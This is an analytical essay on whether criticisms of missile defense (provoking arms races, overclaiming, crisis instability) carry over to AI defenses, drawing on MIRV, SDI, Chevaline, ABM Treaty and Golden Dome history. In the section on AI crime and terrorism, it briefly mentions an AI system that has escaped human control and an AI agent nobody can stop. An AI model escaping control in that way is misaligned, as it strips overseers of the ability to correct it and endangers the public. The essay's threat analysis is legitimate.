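The warning from missile defense consists of three charges. The first is that defense provokes a rival into building more weapons, or new kinds of weapons, until the defender faces a greater threat than before. Even a rival that isn't aggressive may do this, because a government that relies on retaliation for its safety wants to be sure that enough of its missiles would get through, and it has good reason to assume the defense will work well. Michael O'Hanlon observes in Brookings' *An Iron Dome for America?* that each side may overrate the other's defenses and underrate its own. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond.

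Overclaiming means promising much more protection than a defense can deliver. *Missing the Mark* (2026), by the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, estimates that the United States has spent more than $450 billion since the 1960s without demonstrating a reliable defense against ICBMs. Builders may also understate the price. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion, but the Congressional Budget Office projects about $1.2 trillion over two decades, according to Brookings' *Golden Dome* (2026). Besides wasting money, exaggerated claims can do harm by leading a government to take more risks or neglect other protection.

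Missile defense can be destabilizing in a crisis. A defense that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Its owner might then be tempted to strike first, and a rival who feared this might fire before losing the chance. Boost-phase defenses also leave very little time for a decision. The physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that such defenses would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes.

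Lamb and Grego argue that rivals may fear a missile defense even if it does not work, because they respond to what it might do in the future as well as to what it can do now. Missiles and submarines take years to build, so a government may not want to wait to see whether a program with a budget in the hundreds of billions of dollars succeeds. A defense could therefore provoke a buildup and still fail to stop the missiles.

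This explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim that missile defense provokes buildups hard to disprove. If even a useless defense can provoke a buildup, a government that wanted more missiles for other reasons can always blame the defense. Only evidence about why governments made particular decisions can show whether the defense caused a buildup or served as an excuse for it.

### Saving lives instead of avenging them

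Supporters of missile defense argue that deterrence could fail, and that retaliation would then kill millions more people without saving anyone. When Reagan announced SDI in 1983, he asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?"

The physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar argument in the 1980s. The National Interest's *The Future of Missile Defense* (2024) recounts his view that Americans should prefer live Americans to dead Russians, and should not base their safety on a promise of mutual destruction. He wanted the two superpowers to reduce their missiles step by step while their defenses improved, since he did not expect defenses to be enough on their own. The two measures support each other, because a few dozen interceptors matter little against thousands of warheads but could matter a great deal against twenty.

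Reagan described an even stricter sequence in a 1985 interview with Soviet journalists, which Arms Control Wonk's *SDI RIP* (2013) quotes. He said the United States would not deploy its defense until it had eliminated its offensive missiles, and he repeated his offer to share the defense with Moscow. A defense deployed in that order would have been insurance against cheating, and the Soviet government would have had little reason to see it as preparation for an attack. But Moscow had only Reagan's word for this, which would not have bound later presidents.

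The strategist Herman Kahn supported missile defense for different reasons. According to Deaile, Kahn expected an imperfect shield but thought it could reduce deaths, help the country recover and make it harder for an attacker to know which targets would survive. He also believed that American threats would be more credible if the population had some protection. Critics fear a similar effect, because a government that feels protected may be more willing to escalate.

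Reagan's opponents thought his question avoided the real issue. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, complained in 1985 that calling deterrence immoral undermined the foundation of Western security when nothing was ready to replace it. Four other former officials, including McNamara, said of SDI that "the end is unattainable, the means hare-brained, and the cost staggering."

The question also ignores the possibility that a defense will change the likelihood of war. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill 100 million people without a defense and 50 million with one. If the defense more than doubles the chance of war, it raises the expected number of deaths. The moral case therefore depends heavily, though not entirely, on whether the defense is in fact destabilizing. Someone who believes that threatening to kill civilians is wrong in itself might accept some extra risk to stop making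 that threat.

### The case for a thin shield

Missile defense is easiest to justify as a thin shield, one that could stop a few missiles but not a full Russian or Chinese attack. Deterrence cannot prevent an accidental launch, and it may not stop an officer who fires without orders. It might also fail against the leader of a small state who expects to lose power or be killed anyway.

O'Hanlon supports a proposal of this kind by Robert Soofer of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute. Soofer would add limited defenses around important military sites and some cities. These could stop accidental or unauthorized launches and small attacks by a state such as North Korea.

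Missile defenses might also discourage a larger power from using a small nuclear strike to frighten the United States into giving way. Without them, an attacker could fire one or two missiles and hope that Washington would not risk all-out war in reply. Defenses would force the attacker to fire many more, and Washington would be less likely to treat that as a limited strike.

O'Hanlon expects a thin shield to carry less risk of an arms race. Russia has more than 1,000 warheads on its long-range missiles. Even if each of the 44 American interceptors destroyed a warhead, more than 950 would remain, so the shield would not seriously threaten Russia's ability to retaliate.

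A thin shield can still be expensive. The first Bush administration considered one with radars and interceptors at half a dozen inland sites, estimated to cost $100 billion, and O'Hanlon writes that it seemed not quite worth the price. It may also be hard to convince rivals that the shield is thin. The United States has hundreds of interceptors, based on ships and mobile launchers, that were built for shorter-range threats. O'Hanlon notes that some may now be able to help against long-range missiles if they are in the right place. This would let the government assemble a shield quickly, but a Russian or Chinese planner would find it harder to judge its limits.

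Limited defenses also do not always stay limited. The Atlantic Council notes that Golden Dome reverses the policy of limited defense that the United States had followed since 1999. Supporters consider the change justified. In January 2026, CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America* called the case for the program strong, though it said the administration had largely failed to make that case. But anyone in Moscow or Beijing who doubted in 1999 that the American shield would stay limited now has some evidence for that doubt.

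### Why AI crime and terrorism may be different

Even if every criticism of missile defense is right, the same criticisms may not apply to AI. A nuclear standoff involves a few governments, each with a great deal to lose, and a single warhead that gets through the defense can destroy a city. Criminals and terrorists who use AI are more numerous and often harder to deter, and many of their attacks do much less damage.

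The number of attackers matters because a defense can provoke only a rival who watches it and has the means to respond. Russia and China can build more missiles when the United States builds more interceptors. When one bank improves its software, a gang that steals passwords is unlikely to start an arms race and will probably look for an easier target. This can move the harm without reducing it, and The Course Correct warns that attempts to strengthen defense often merely relocate the attacker's advantage. The problem is smaller if the better software is cheap enough for every bank to install.

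Missile defense is destabilizing when it weakens a threat of retaliation that a rival relies on for its safety. A terrorist working alone usually has no such threat to lose. Hendrycks and his co-authors similarly distinguish between the two, proposing to deter rival states and to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands. They also note that victims may be unable to trace an AI-assisted cyberattack, which makes retaliation difficult.

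The Course Correct concedes that when a lone attacker uses bioterrorism, the defender is known in advance. There is then only one cost ratio to consider and nothing to multiply it by. The concession does not cover every opponent, because a well-funded terrorist group or an AI system that had escaped human control might still give a government reason to strike first.

Defenses also differ in how many leaks they can tolerate. Iron Dome has a claimed success rate of 96 percent, according to Deaile, and a rocket that gets past it may kill people in one building or street. If an enemy fired 1,000 nuclear warheads at a shield with the same success rate, 40 would get through. A filter that blocked 96 percent of fraudulent messages would be a success despite the ones it missed, because it would prevent most of the losses from fraud.

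Some AI threats leave far less room for leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a small release of a contagious pathogen can grow into a worldwide disaster, and that one person could unleash an AI agent that nobody can stop. Defense is then harder when there are many attackers. If a defense stops 99 percent of attempts and 100 groups each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Defenders may still get a second chance that they wouldn't have after a warhead hit its target, since a virus that has infected a hundred people is not yet a pandemic.

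The comparison is also much closer when governments use AI against each other. A state that relies on submarines for its safety would have reason to fear an AI system that could find them, even if the system's owner described it as defensive.

### The questions that divide the two views

Part of the disagreement is over whether American defenses led Soviet, Russian and Chinese leaders to build weapons that they would not otherwise have built. If those leaders had other reasons, the case that missile defense provoked them is weaker, and there is less cause for concern that AI defenses would provoke rivals. Another part is over why missile defenses fell short of their builders' promises. That record counts against AI defenses only if they share its causes, such as unrealistic tests or an enemy who can adapt after seeing the defense.

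Other questions need a separate answer for each AI defense: whether an attacker can cancel an improvement as cheaply as a missile designer can add a decoy balloon, how much damage one successful attack would do, and whether the defense would take away something a rival government needs for its own safety. A program that repairs flaws in hospital software and one that tracks nuclear submarines could both be called defensive, but only the second threatens a rival's ability to retaliate.

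## Whether missile defenses caused offensive buildups

The claim that missile defense provokes rivals owes much of its influence to a speech Robert McNamara gave in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. He said a heavy American defense would strongly motivate the Soviet Union to add enough offensive weapons to "cancel out our defensive advantage", and he called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" (University of Toronto, *18 September 1967*).

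McNamara had made the argument in private with numbers. He estimated that if the United States built a $10 billion defense, the Soviet Union did nothing, and the United States then struck first, about 70 million Soviet citizens would die, but Soviet retaliation would kill only about 15 million Americans. He thought Moscow would have to respond by adding weapons until it could again kill something like 80 million Americans. Washington would then have to expand both its defense and its offensive forces, and he expected the cycle to last two decades.

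McNamara had tried this reasoning on the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". McNamara's San Francisco speech was an awkward argument for restraint, since he also used it to announce the Sentinel system. He presented Sentinel as a thin defense against China, too small to set off the cycle. But in a memo to President Johnson that August, his special assistant, Rostow (1967), noted that Sentinel could also protect American missiles against a Soviet attack "to a significant degree".

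If McNamara was right, a rival's buildup should start after the defense does, include features that help weapons get through it, and slow down if the defense goes away. People who say that missile defense "caused an arms race" often do not specify what kind of response they mean, though different responses do different harm. A larger arsenal raises the number of people a war could kill. A new kind of weapon may add danger without adding warheads, and the loss of an arms control agreement may do harm only years later.

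### American multiple-warhead missiles

The Soviet Union began building its defense around Moscow in the early 1960s. The United States deployed its first MIRVs, missiles whose warheads can each strike a separate target, on land in 1970 and at sea in 1971. Soviet versions followed in 1975 and 1978. According to a review published by the Arms Control Association, MIRVs did more than any other technical advance to enlarge Cold War arsenals. Whether missile defenses caused the buildup therefore depends largely on whether Moscow's interceptors were the reason for MIRVs.

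Several American officials said they were. McNamara's plans in late 1966 described faster work on Poseidon, a new submarine missile, as a hedge against a Soviet threat that included a full-scale missile defense. In 1974 a senator asked Defense Secretary James Schlesinger whether the United States needed MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no such defense. "We would not deploy it in the absence of ABM," Schlesinger replied, according to Krepon, in *Why MIRV?*

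Other officials gave a different account. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the decision, quotes an answer that John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, gave to Congress in the late 1960s. Foster said that in 1961 and 1962 planners found they had more targets than Minuteman missiles, and that splitting each missile's payload let them cover the targets with fewer missiles. He said they realized only later that the same idea would work against a missile defense. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defense secretary, said Congress had been funding the research before anyone knew about the Moscow deployment.

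These witnesses had policies to defend. Laird's administration wanted money for the Safeguard missile defense, so admitting that Soviet interceptors had prompted an American buildup would have been inconvenient. Schlesinger had to explain why the United States still wanted MIRVs after the ABM Treaty had limited Soviet defenses.

The weapon's design offers some evidence that does not depend on anyone's motives. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter told the Senate in 1969 that an attacker who only wants to get past a city's defense can release several warheads that fall around the same target. Aiming each warhead separately is useful for hitting separate targets. However, the interceptors of the time carried nuclear warheads, and one explosion might destroy several attacking warheads if they flew close together. Separate aiming allowed wider spacing, so it also helped attackers get past a defense,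 but only hitting separate targets required it.

The Navy's Poseidon missile shows how the two purposes became mixed. In November 1963 the Navy received permission to define a successor to its Polaris missile that would be better at reaching defended cities and industry. In summer 1964 an Air Force contractor proposed separately aimed warheads, and that November the Pentagon told the Navy to include them, along with more accurate guidance. With these changes, Poseidon could threaten hardened military targets as well as cities. Soviet defenses help explain why the Navy wanted a new missile, but they explain less about its final design.

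Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, similarly distinguished McNamara's reasons for wanting MIRVs from those of the armed services. McNamara wanted them because the Soviet Union might someday build a large defense, and real warheads were a more reliable way to get through it than decoys. The armed services wanted them because more warheads could destroy more targets. MIRVs also helped McNamara argue that an American missile defense would be futile, since the Soviet Union could build MIRVs too, and they let him refuse the generals' requests for more missiles while still giving them more warheads.

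Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), a detailed history the case study draws on, also rejects a single cause. Greenwood attributed the program to a combination of technical opportunity, bureaucratic politics, senior officials' preferences and uncertainty about what the Soviet Union was doing. Nearly everyone with a say in the decision had some reason to want MIRVs. In his San Francisco speech, McNamara had partly acknowledged that there was more than one cause when he also blamed a "mad momentum" in the development of new weapons, as Time reported.

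The ABM Treaty then provided something close to an experiment. After 1972 Moscow could have no more than 100 interceptors at a site, yet the United States kept deploying MIRVs, and its submarines came to carry more than 5,000 warheads. Nixon's officials never seriously considered giving MIRVs up. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) mentions pressure from the Pentagon and its supporters in Congress, and the difficulty of verifying a ban, but says neither was decisive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* points out that arms control itself also encouraged each side to put more warheads on every missile, because the negotiators limited missiles and bombers but not warheads.

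The Moscow system probably led the United States to adopt MIRVs sooner, and it certainly made them easier to justify. But it does not account for most of the warheads the United States later deployed.

### Targeting Moscow, and Britain's Chevaline

Two other responses to the Moscow system are easier to attribute to it. The first was a change in the American war plan, which by 1968 assigned more than 100 intercontinental missiles, about a tenth of the force, to attack Soviet missile defenses and their radars. The Soviet Union eventually installed 64 interceptors around the capital. An American planner who wanted to be sure of destroying Moscow had to assume that every interceptor might work and add enough warheads to exhaust them or destroy the radars first. Moscow would have been a major target anyway because it was the center of Soviet government and command. But the interceptor sites were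 new targets, and the people living near them were in more danger as a result.

The United States could do this with missiles it already had, while Britain could not. The Royal Navy had four Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each, but could count on having only one at sea at any time. Each missile carried three warheads that fell close together on the same target. British governments believed their deterrent had to be able to destroy Moscow, a requirement known as the "Moscow criterion". They doubted that 16 missiles could do so once the interceptors were in place.

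Britain responded with Chevaline, a program to modify the Polaris missile. Engineers removed one of the three warheads, hardened the other two against the effects of nuclear interceptors, and used the space for decoys and a maneuvering carrier that spread the warheads and decoys out in flight. Conservative and Labour governments hid the work from the public until January 1980, when the defense secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that it would cost about £1 billion. Chevaline entered service in 1982.

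Chevaline is the clearest case of a missile defense producing a new offensive weapon. Its decoys had no use except to get past missile defenses, and the project began only after the Soviet defense appeared. Yet it did not enlarge the British force, since a submarine that had carried 48 warheads now carried 32. Britain could also have dropped the Moscow criterion and threatened other cities instead, but its leaders chose to pay the added cost that the Soviet defense imposed.

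### Wohlstetter's attack on the arms-race model

By the early 1970s, many American critics of the Pentagon believed that the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces, built too much in response, and so drove the Soviet Union to build more. In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested whether the United States had in fact overestimated Soviet forces. He collected 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that American defense secretaries had presented to Congress from 1962 on, and compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by 1972.

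The forecasts were usually too low. Soviet deployments exceeded the middle of the predicted range in 49 of the 51 cases and the top of the range in 42. Wohlstetter (1974) added in a second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"*, that the increase in Soviet missiles was on average at least double what the secretaries had expected.

He also could not find an American spiral. In constant 1974 dollars, spending on strategic forces fell from more than $19 billion in its peak years around 1960 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of American strategic weapons fell by more than half from its peak. Even the number of strategic warheads, including those on defensive weapons, was lower in 1972 than in 1964.

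Wohlstetter also disputed the logic of the action-reaction model. A government that expects its rival to match whatever it does may decide that a program is not worth starting. McNamara, who made the model famous, had rejected a thick defense of American cities for this reason, and so had responded to a large Soviet threat by holding back. Wohlstetter argued that if "reaction" can mean building more, building less or doing nothing, the theory is an empty truism.

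This is a strong argument against any claim that buildups follow automatically, but it is weaker support for missile defense. The forecasts he checked were of Soviet missiles and bombers, while the error that mattered for MIRVs was about Soviet interceptors. American planners prepared for a nationwide defense that the Soviets never built.

Wohlstetter's measures also fail to capture what MIRVs added. He relied partly on "equivalent megatonnage", which raises each warhead's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds, because a large bomb wastes much of its energy on ground close to the explosion. A ten-megaton warhead scores 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, on this measure. Ten warheads of 50 kilotons, the kind of load Poseidon carried, score 10 × 0.05^(2/3), or about 1.4. Replacing the large warhead with the ten small ones would therefore count as a cut of more than two-thirds. But *The Origin of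 MIRV* cites testimony by the defense official Paul Nitze that the ten could destroy ten times as many airfields or other unprotected military targets, and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos.

An article in The New York Review of Books criticized Wohlstetter, arguing that Soviet forces had seldom exceeded the intelligence agencies' worst case, but he had chosen the secretaries' forecasts partly because their upper figures were higher than the agencies' own. Another critic, the former defense official Paul C. Warnke, did not dispute the numbers. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke 2019), written by his grandson, summarizes his view that the superpowers were like "apes on a treadmill", each copying the other in pursuit of a useless advantage. Paul Warnke wanted the United States to suspend some programs and see whether Moscow did the same.

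The disagreement has continued. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a research group that favors strong nuclear forces, updated Wohlstetter's case and complained that critics use the action-reaction account against almost every American weapons program. The strategist Colin Gray, an ally of Wohlstetter, had already found some middle ground. He agreed that "arms race" was a misleading term, but in *Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray, 1982) he also described each superpower as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programs. These views are compatible because rivals can watch each other closely without matching each other missile for missile.

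### The Soviet response to SDI

Historians can use Soviet records to study the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party official in charge of the defense industry. With these papers, historians can distinguish what Soviet institutions planned from what they built, and new projects from old ones with new labels.

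Reagan's 1983 speech at first changed very little in Soviet weapons planning. A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototype laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet defense industry was more excited than the scientists, because it could use the American program to argue for funding a Soviet one.

In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs, D-20 for ground-based missile defenses and SK-1000 for space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. Most of the projects in them had existed for years, although together they looked like a Soviet SDI. Skif, an orbiting laser, dated from 1976. SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite project, even the Mir space station, probably because the industry expected an anti-SDI label to protect the projects' budgets. A mock-up of Skif failed to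 reach orbit in May 1987, and work on the laser spacecraft stopped within months.

The Soviet leadership then turned to cheaper ways of defeating an American missile defense. In October 1986, two days after Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree on deep arms cuts at their summit in Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. By the following July it had a detailed plan. Engineers proposed engines that would burn out sooner, heat-absorbing coatings, and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. Another proposal would have given the heavy SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so that a single launch would present eight targets while the engines were still firing.

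The Soviet Union deployed none of the measures in this missile program. They were contingency plans in case arms reduction talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet Union could not have fitted them to its missiles before the next generation arrived in the mid-1990s. Three other projects reached flight tests by 1990. Two were anti-satellite weapons, one of which was in service from 1991 to 1993. The third, Albatros, was a gliding warhead designed to evade missile defenses by traveling mostly through the atmosphere.

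Moric writes that SDI encouraged a buildup of Soviet offensive forces. Podvig's evidence supports the narrower claim that SDI prompted the Soviet Union to design better missiles and keep its large ones, contrary to the American hope that a shield would make them a bad investment. Podvig found no sign that SDI led the Soviet Union to deploy a larger arsenal. Soviet leaders were very reluctant to respond that way, and a modernization cycle that began around 1983 was already replacing their missiles.

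SDI harmed arms control more directly, by delaying agreements that the two countries later reached. At Reykjavik the Soviet Union offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. A year later it dropped its demand for limits on SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Podvig attributes this change partly to the countermeasure plans, because they gave Soviet leaders confidence that they could defeat an American shield if one were ever built.

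### Russia after the ABM Treaty

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

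The loss of START II is the strongest case of missile defense ending an arms control agreement. The Russian parliament had approved the treaty on the condition that the ABM Treaty survive. But START II had never entered into force, and many Russian officials welcomed its end because it would have forced Russia to scrap its best missiles and pay for new ones with single warheads.

The largest American step toward a national missile defense in decades, withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, came just before a decade of deep cuts in American and Russian arsenals. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that missile defense always produces more warheads. In May 2002, with the withdrawal already under way, Bush and Putin agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each by the end of 2012. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550. START I had allowed 6,000,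 although under different counting rules.

The United States and Russia made cuts partly because neither needed its Cold War arsenal, and Russia could not afford to replace all of its aging missiles. The American defense was also small. Russia might have cut further without it, but there is no way to measure how much further.

Russia did build new kinds of weapons. In a March 2018 speech, Putin presented several of them as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and told foreign governments that they had not listened to Russia before and should listen now. Avangard is a glider released by a missile at the edge of space. It maneuvers through the upper atmosphere, too low for interceptors designed to work in space. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with enough range to fly around radars and interceptors. Poseidon, not to be confused with the older American missile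 of the same name, is a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to attack coastal cities, and missile defenses cannot intercept it. Avangard entered service in December 2019, and Putin announced successful tests of the other two in October 2025.

The designs fit Putin's explanation, since all three avoid the defenses that the United States was building. President Dmitry Medvedev had also warned in 2011 of a new arms race if the two sides could not agree on limits to American defenses, and Putin had promised new offensive weapons in 2016 (Sankaran, 2025, *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*).

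Russia's Avangard glider grew out of Albatros, which Soviet designers had promoted in 1987 as a way to beat SDI. The project outlasted both SDI and the Soviet Union. According to Podvig, when Russia tested the glider again in 2004, officials presented it as an answer to the new American defense plans. Missile defense evidently inspired the idea, but by then the project also had engineers and a design bureau that wanted it to continue. Russia also did not need exotic weapons to get past 44 American interceptors, because its ordinary missiles could overwhelm them. The exotic weapons make more sense as insurance against a much larger future defense, or as a way to gain prestige and bargaining power.

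New START expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor, and missile defense was one of several reasons. The treaty recognized a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia said on signing it that it might withdraw if American defenses grew too much. But when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, it did so mainly because of the conflict over Ukraine. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, and he singled out American plans for interceptors in space as a threat to that arrangement. Golden Dome made a replacement harder to negotiate, but the treaty was already in serious trouble before the program existed.

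Independent estimates for 2025 put Russia and the United States at about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads each. This is above New START's limit mainly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

### China's buildup and Golden Dome

China had much more reason than Russia to worry about a small American defense. In the early 2000s, only about 20 of China's missiles could reach the continental United States. GMD can engage eleven objects, which is a negligible share of Russia's arsenal but more than half of that Chinese force. A defense intended for North Korea could therefore matter to China even if no one in Washington planned it that way.

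China at first responded mostly by improving its weapons rather than building more. By about 2015 it had put multiple warheads on some of its missiles. *The Second Coming of MIRVs*, published by War on the Rocks, interpreted this as an attempt both to overcome American defenses and to show that China had a modern arsenal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives status similar weight, since the United States, Russia, Britain and France all had the technology. In 2021 China tested a glider on a rocket that flew partway around the world in orbit. Such a weapon can approach the United States from the south, away from the large radars that watch the northern routes.

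The rapid growth in China's warhead numbers came later. The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had a little over 200 warheads. Satellite photographs in 2021 showed three new fields with about 300 missile silos between them, and by 2025 the arsenal had reached about 600 warheads. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

The timing of China's buildup does not fit a simple reaction to American interceptors. The United States began deploying them in 2004 and reached 44 in 2017, and the number did not change during China's fastest growth. Chinese leaders had other reasons to want more warheads, including worsening relations with Washington, a possible war over Taiwan and fear that accurate American weapons could destroy a small force on the ground. Still, as Sankaran notes, the Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military said that Chinese leaders were worried about an American breakthrough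 that would negate their missiles. Without access to Chinese records comparable to Kataev's papers, outsiders can't say how much of the buildup this worry explains.

Golden Dome cannot have started the buildup, because the silos are older than the program, but it might make the buildup larger. In May 2025 China and Russia issued a joint statement calling the plan deeply destabilizing, and Brookings' *The right dome for America* (September 2026) warned that the system could cause an arms race without providing the protection it promises. These are objections and forecasts, and evidence of an actual response may not appear before the 2030s because a new missile takes years to develop. Some of what then looks like a response will be weapons that were already on order.

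### Why a poor defense can still provoke

Missiles take years to build, which is one reason a government might respond to a defense that does not work. Another is how military planners deal with uncertainty. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech in San Francisco, McNamara said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it.

Suppose a planner wants 200 warheads to reach their targets. If the rival's defense will stop 10 percent of incoming warheads, the planner needs 200/0.9, or about 222. But a cautious planner who cannot rule out a defense that stops 80 percent will build 200/0.2, or 1,000. If the defense then stops only 10 percent, 900 warheads get through instead of 200, and the rival sees an arsenal far larger than retaliation requires.

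During the 1960s, according to Sankaran, the Pentagon planned against a "greater than expected" Soviet missile defense, one stronger than the highest estimate from the intelligence agencies. Two former officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, later wrote that this planning had produced forces able to destroy half of the Soviet population and 80 percent of its industry. The Pentagon's standard for deterrence was the ability to destroy 20 percent of the population and half of the industry. One of the systems the Pentagon feared, a network of interceptors that the Americans named after Tallinn, turned out to be a defense against aircraft.

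McNamara said in April 1967 that it did not make "much difference what the evidence indicates", because planners had to assume that even a limited Soviet defense might one day become a highly capable one. Russian and Chinese planners can now make the same argument about American defenses, and they have some evidence for it. When Russia objected that the American SM-3 interceptor might stop intercontinental missiles, American officials ridiculed the idea, according to the former State Department official Greg Thielmann. Congress later ordered a test of a newer SM-3 against that kind of target.

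Washington has also revived projects after saying they were unnecessary. In 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled an interceptor that carried several kill vehicles, explaining that it was designed for a more complex threat from China or Russia. The program resumed in 2015. Sankaran attributes such reversals less to a hidden plan than to "technological creep", in which engineers and program managers keep improving a system while no senior official asks how a rival will see it.

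However, planners do not always act on worst-case assumptions. In 1987, Soviet leaders faced SDI, an American program far more ambitious than anything McNamara had worried about, and they responded with studies and a few tests. They had good information about the program, cheap countermeasures in reserve, and time to use them. Much of that time came from the ABM Treaty, because the United States could not have deployed a national defense without first violating or leaving it.

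## Whether missile defenses worked as their builders claimed

No country has fired a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile at another, so nobody has seen a strategic missile defense succeed or fail in war. The evidence comes from tests, outside reviews of the technology, and regional missile defenses, which militaries have used in combat many times.

Doubts about SDI began with people close to the program. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger spoke of a "thoroughly reliable and total" defense. James Fletcher, a former head of NASA who led one of the studies Reagan ordered after his 1983 speech, expected much less. His summary, quoted in an essay in the New York Review of Books, was that "there is no such thing as a nuclear umbrella."

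### The X-ray laser

The boldest claims concerned a laser powered by a nuclear bomb. Physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, planned to surround a bomb with thin rods and explode it in space. In the instant before the blast destroyed them, the rods would turn some of the bomb's energy into narrow X-ray beams that could strike several missiles at once. The laboratory named its first design Excalibur and a much brighter successor Super-Excalibur.

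Edward Teller, co-founder of Livermore and co-inventor of the hydrogen bomb, promoted the laser in letters to senior officials. In December 1983 he wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the program was ready for engineering. A year later he told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that one Super-Excalibur device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. At the time Super-Excalibur existed mainly on paper, and the laboratory had never tested it in a nuclear explosion.

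Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons development at Livermore, thought the letters far too optimistic. He drafted a correction to Nitze, calling such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely." Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it, so Woodruff gave Nitze his view in person and left nothing in writing. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985. The following February, Batzel told a House committee that there were "no data" to support Teller's claim about the desk-sized device.

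But Woodruff was not a consistent skeptic. In *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, compared his statements with Teller's. It found that Livermore's official briefings, some of them Woodruff's, had made claims similar to most of those he criticized. In another unsent letter, he had wanted to soften Teller's "quantitative agreement" to "qualitative," but about two weeks later he wrote to Keyworth and other officials that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Livermore scientists who knew the program disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. When Representative Pete Stark pressed for a retraction, GAO stood by its findings, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

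Livermore never produced a usable Excalibur weapon. Its official forecasts assumed more money than the program received, so supporters could blame the budget when the program missed the forecast dates.

In 1987 the American Physical Society reviewed directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams. Its study group, which had access to classified research, concluded that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense. The group expected researchers to need a decade or more just to learn whether such weapons could work and survive an attack.

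SDI officials called the study too pessimistic. In a 2010 test, an American laser aboard a Boeing 747 destroyed a short-range missile in flight. But the Pentagon then ended the program, partly because the aircraft would have had to fly very close to an enemy's launch sites. No country has deployed a laser that can stop an ICBM.

### The 1984 Homing Overlay test

In June 1984, an Army interceptor hit a mock warhead in space for the first time, in the last of four tests in the Homing Overlay Experiment. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* reports that four former Reagan administration officials told the New York Times in 1993 that the program had rigged the test and that a beacon on the target had guided the interceptor. William Inglis, the experiment's civilian director, told Time that the beacon was there only for safety on the test range.

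GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) rejected the main accusation, finding that the interceptor had located the target with its own infrared sensor and destroyed it by hitting it. But the report confirmed that the Army had planned a deception for the first two tests in the series, in 1983. The Army had equipped the target to make a near miss look like a hit, hoping to influence Soviet views of American defenses. Both interceptors missed, and the plan did not affect either result. The Pentagon dropped the plan before the third test and never told Congress about it.

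The Army had also made the target in the successful test brighter in infrared light to help the sensor find it. GAO considered this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform, and it found that the Army had not misrepresented the result. But the Pentagon did not report the change to Congress. A bright target suited an experiment meant to show that a collision was possible. The hit was good evidence about guidance, but weak evidence about how the interceptor would perform against a warhead that an enemy had cooled or hidden inside a balloon.

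### The argument over SDI's software

SDI would have needed software to detect an attack, track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to them, all within minutes. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years, served on a panel advising the program on this problem until he resigned in June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software.

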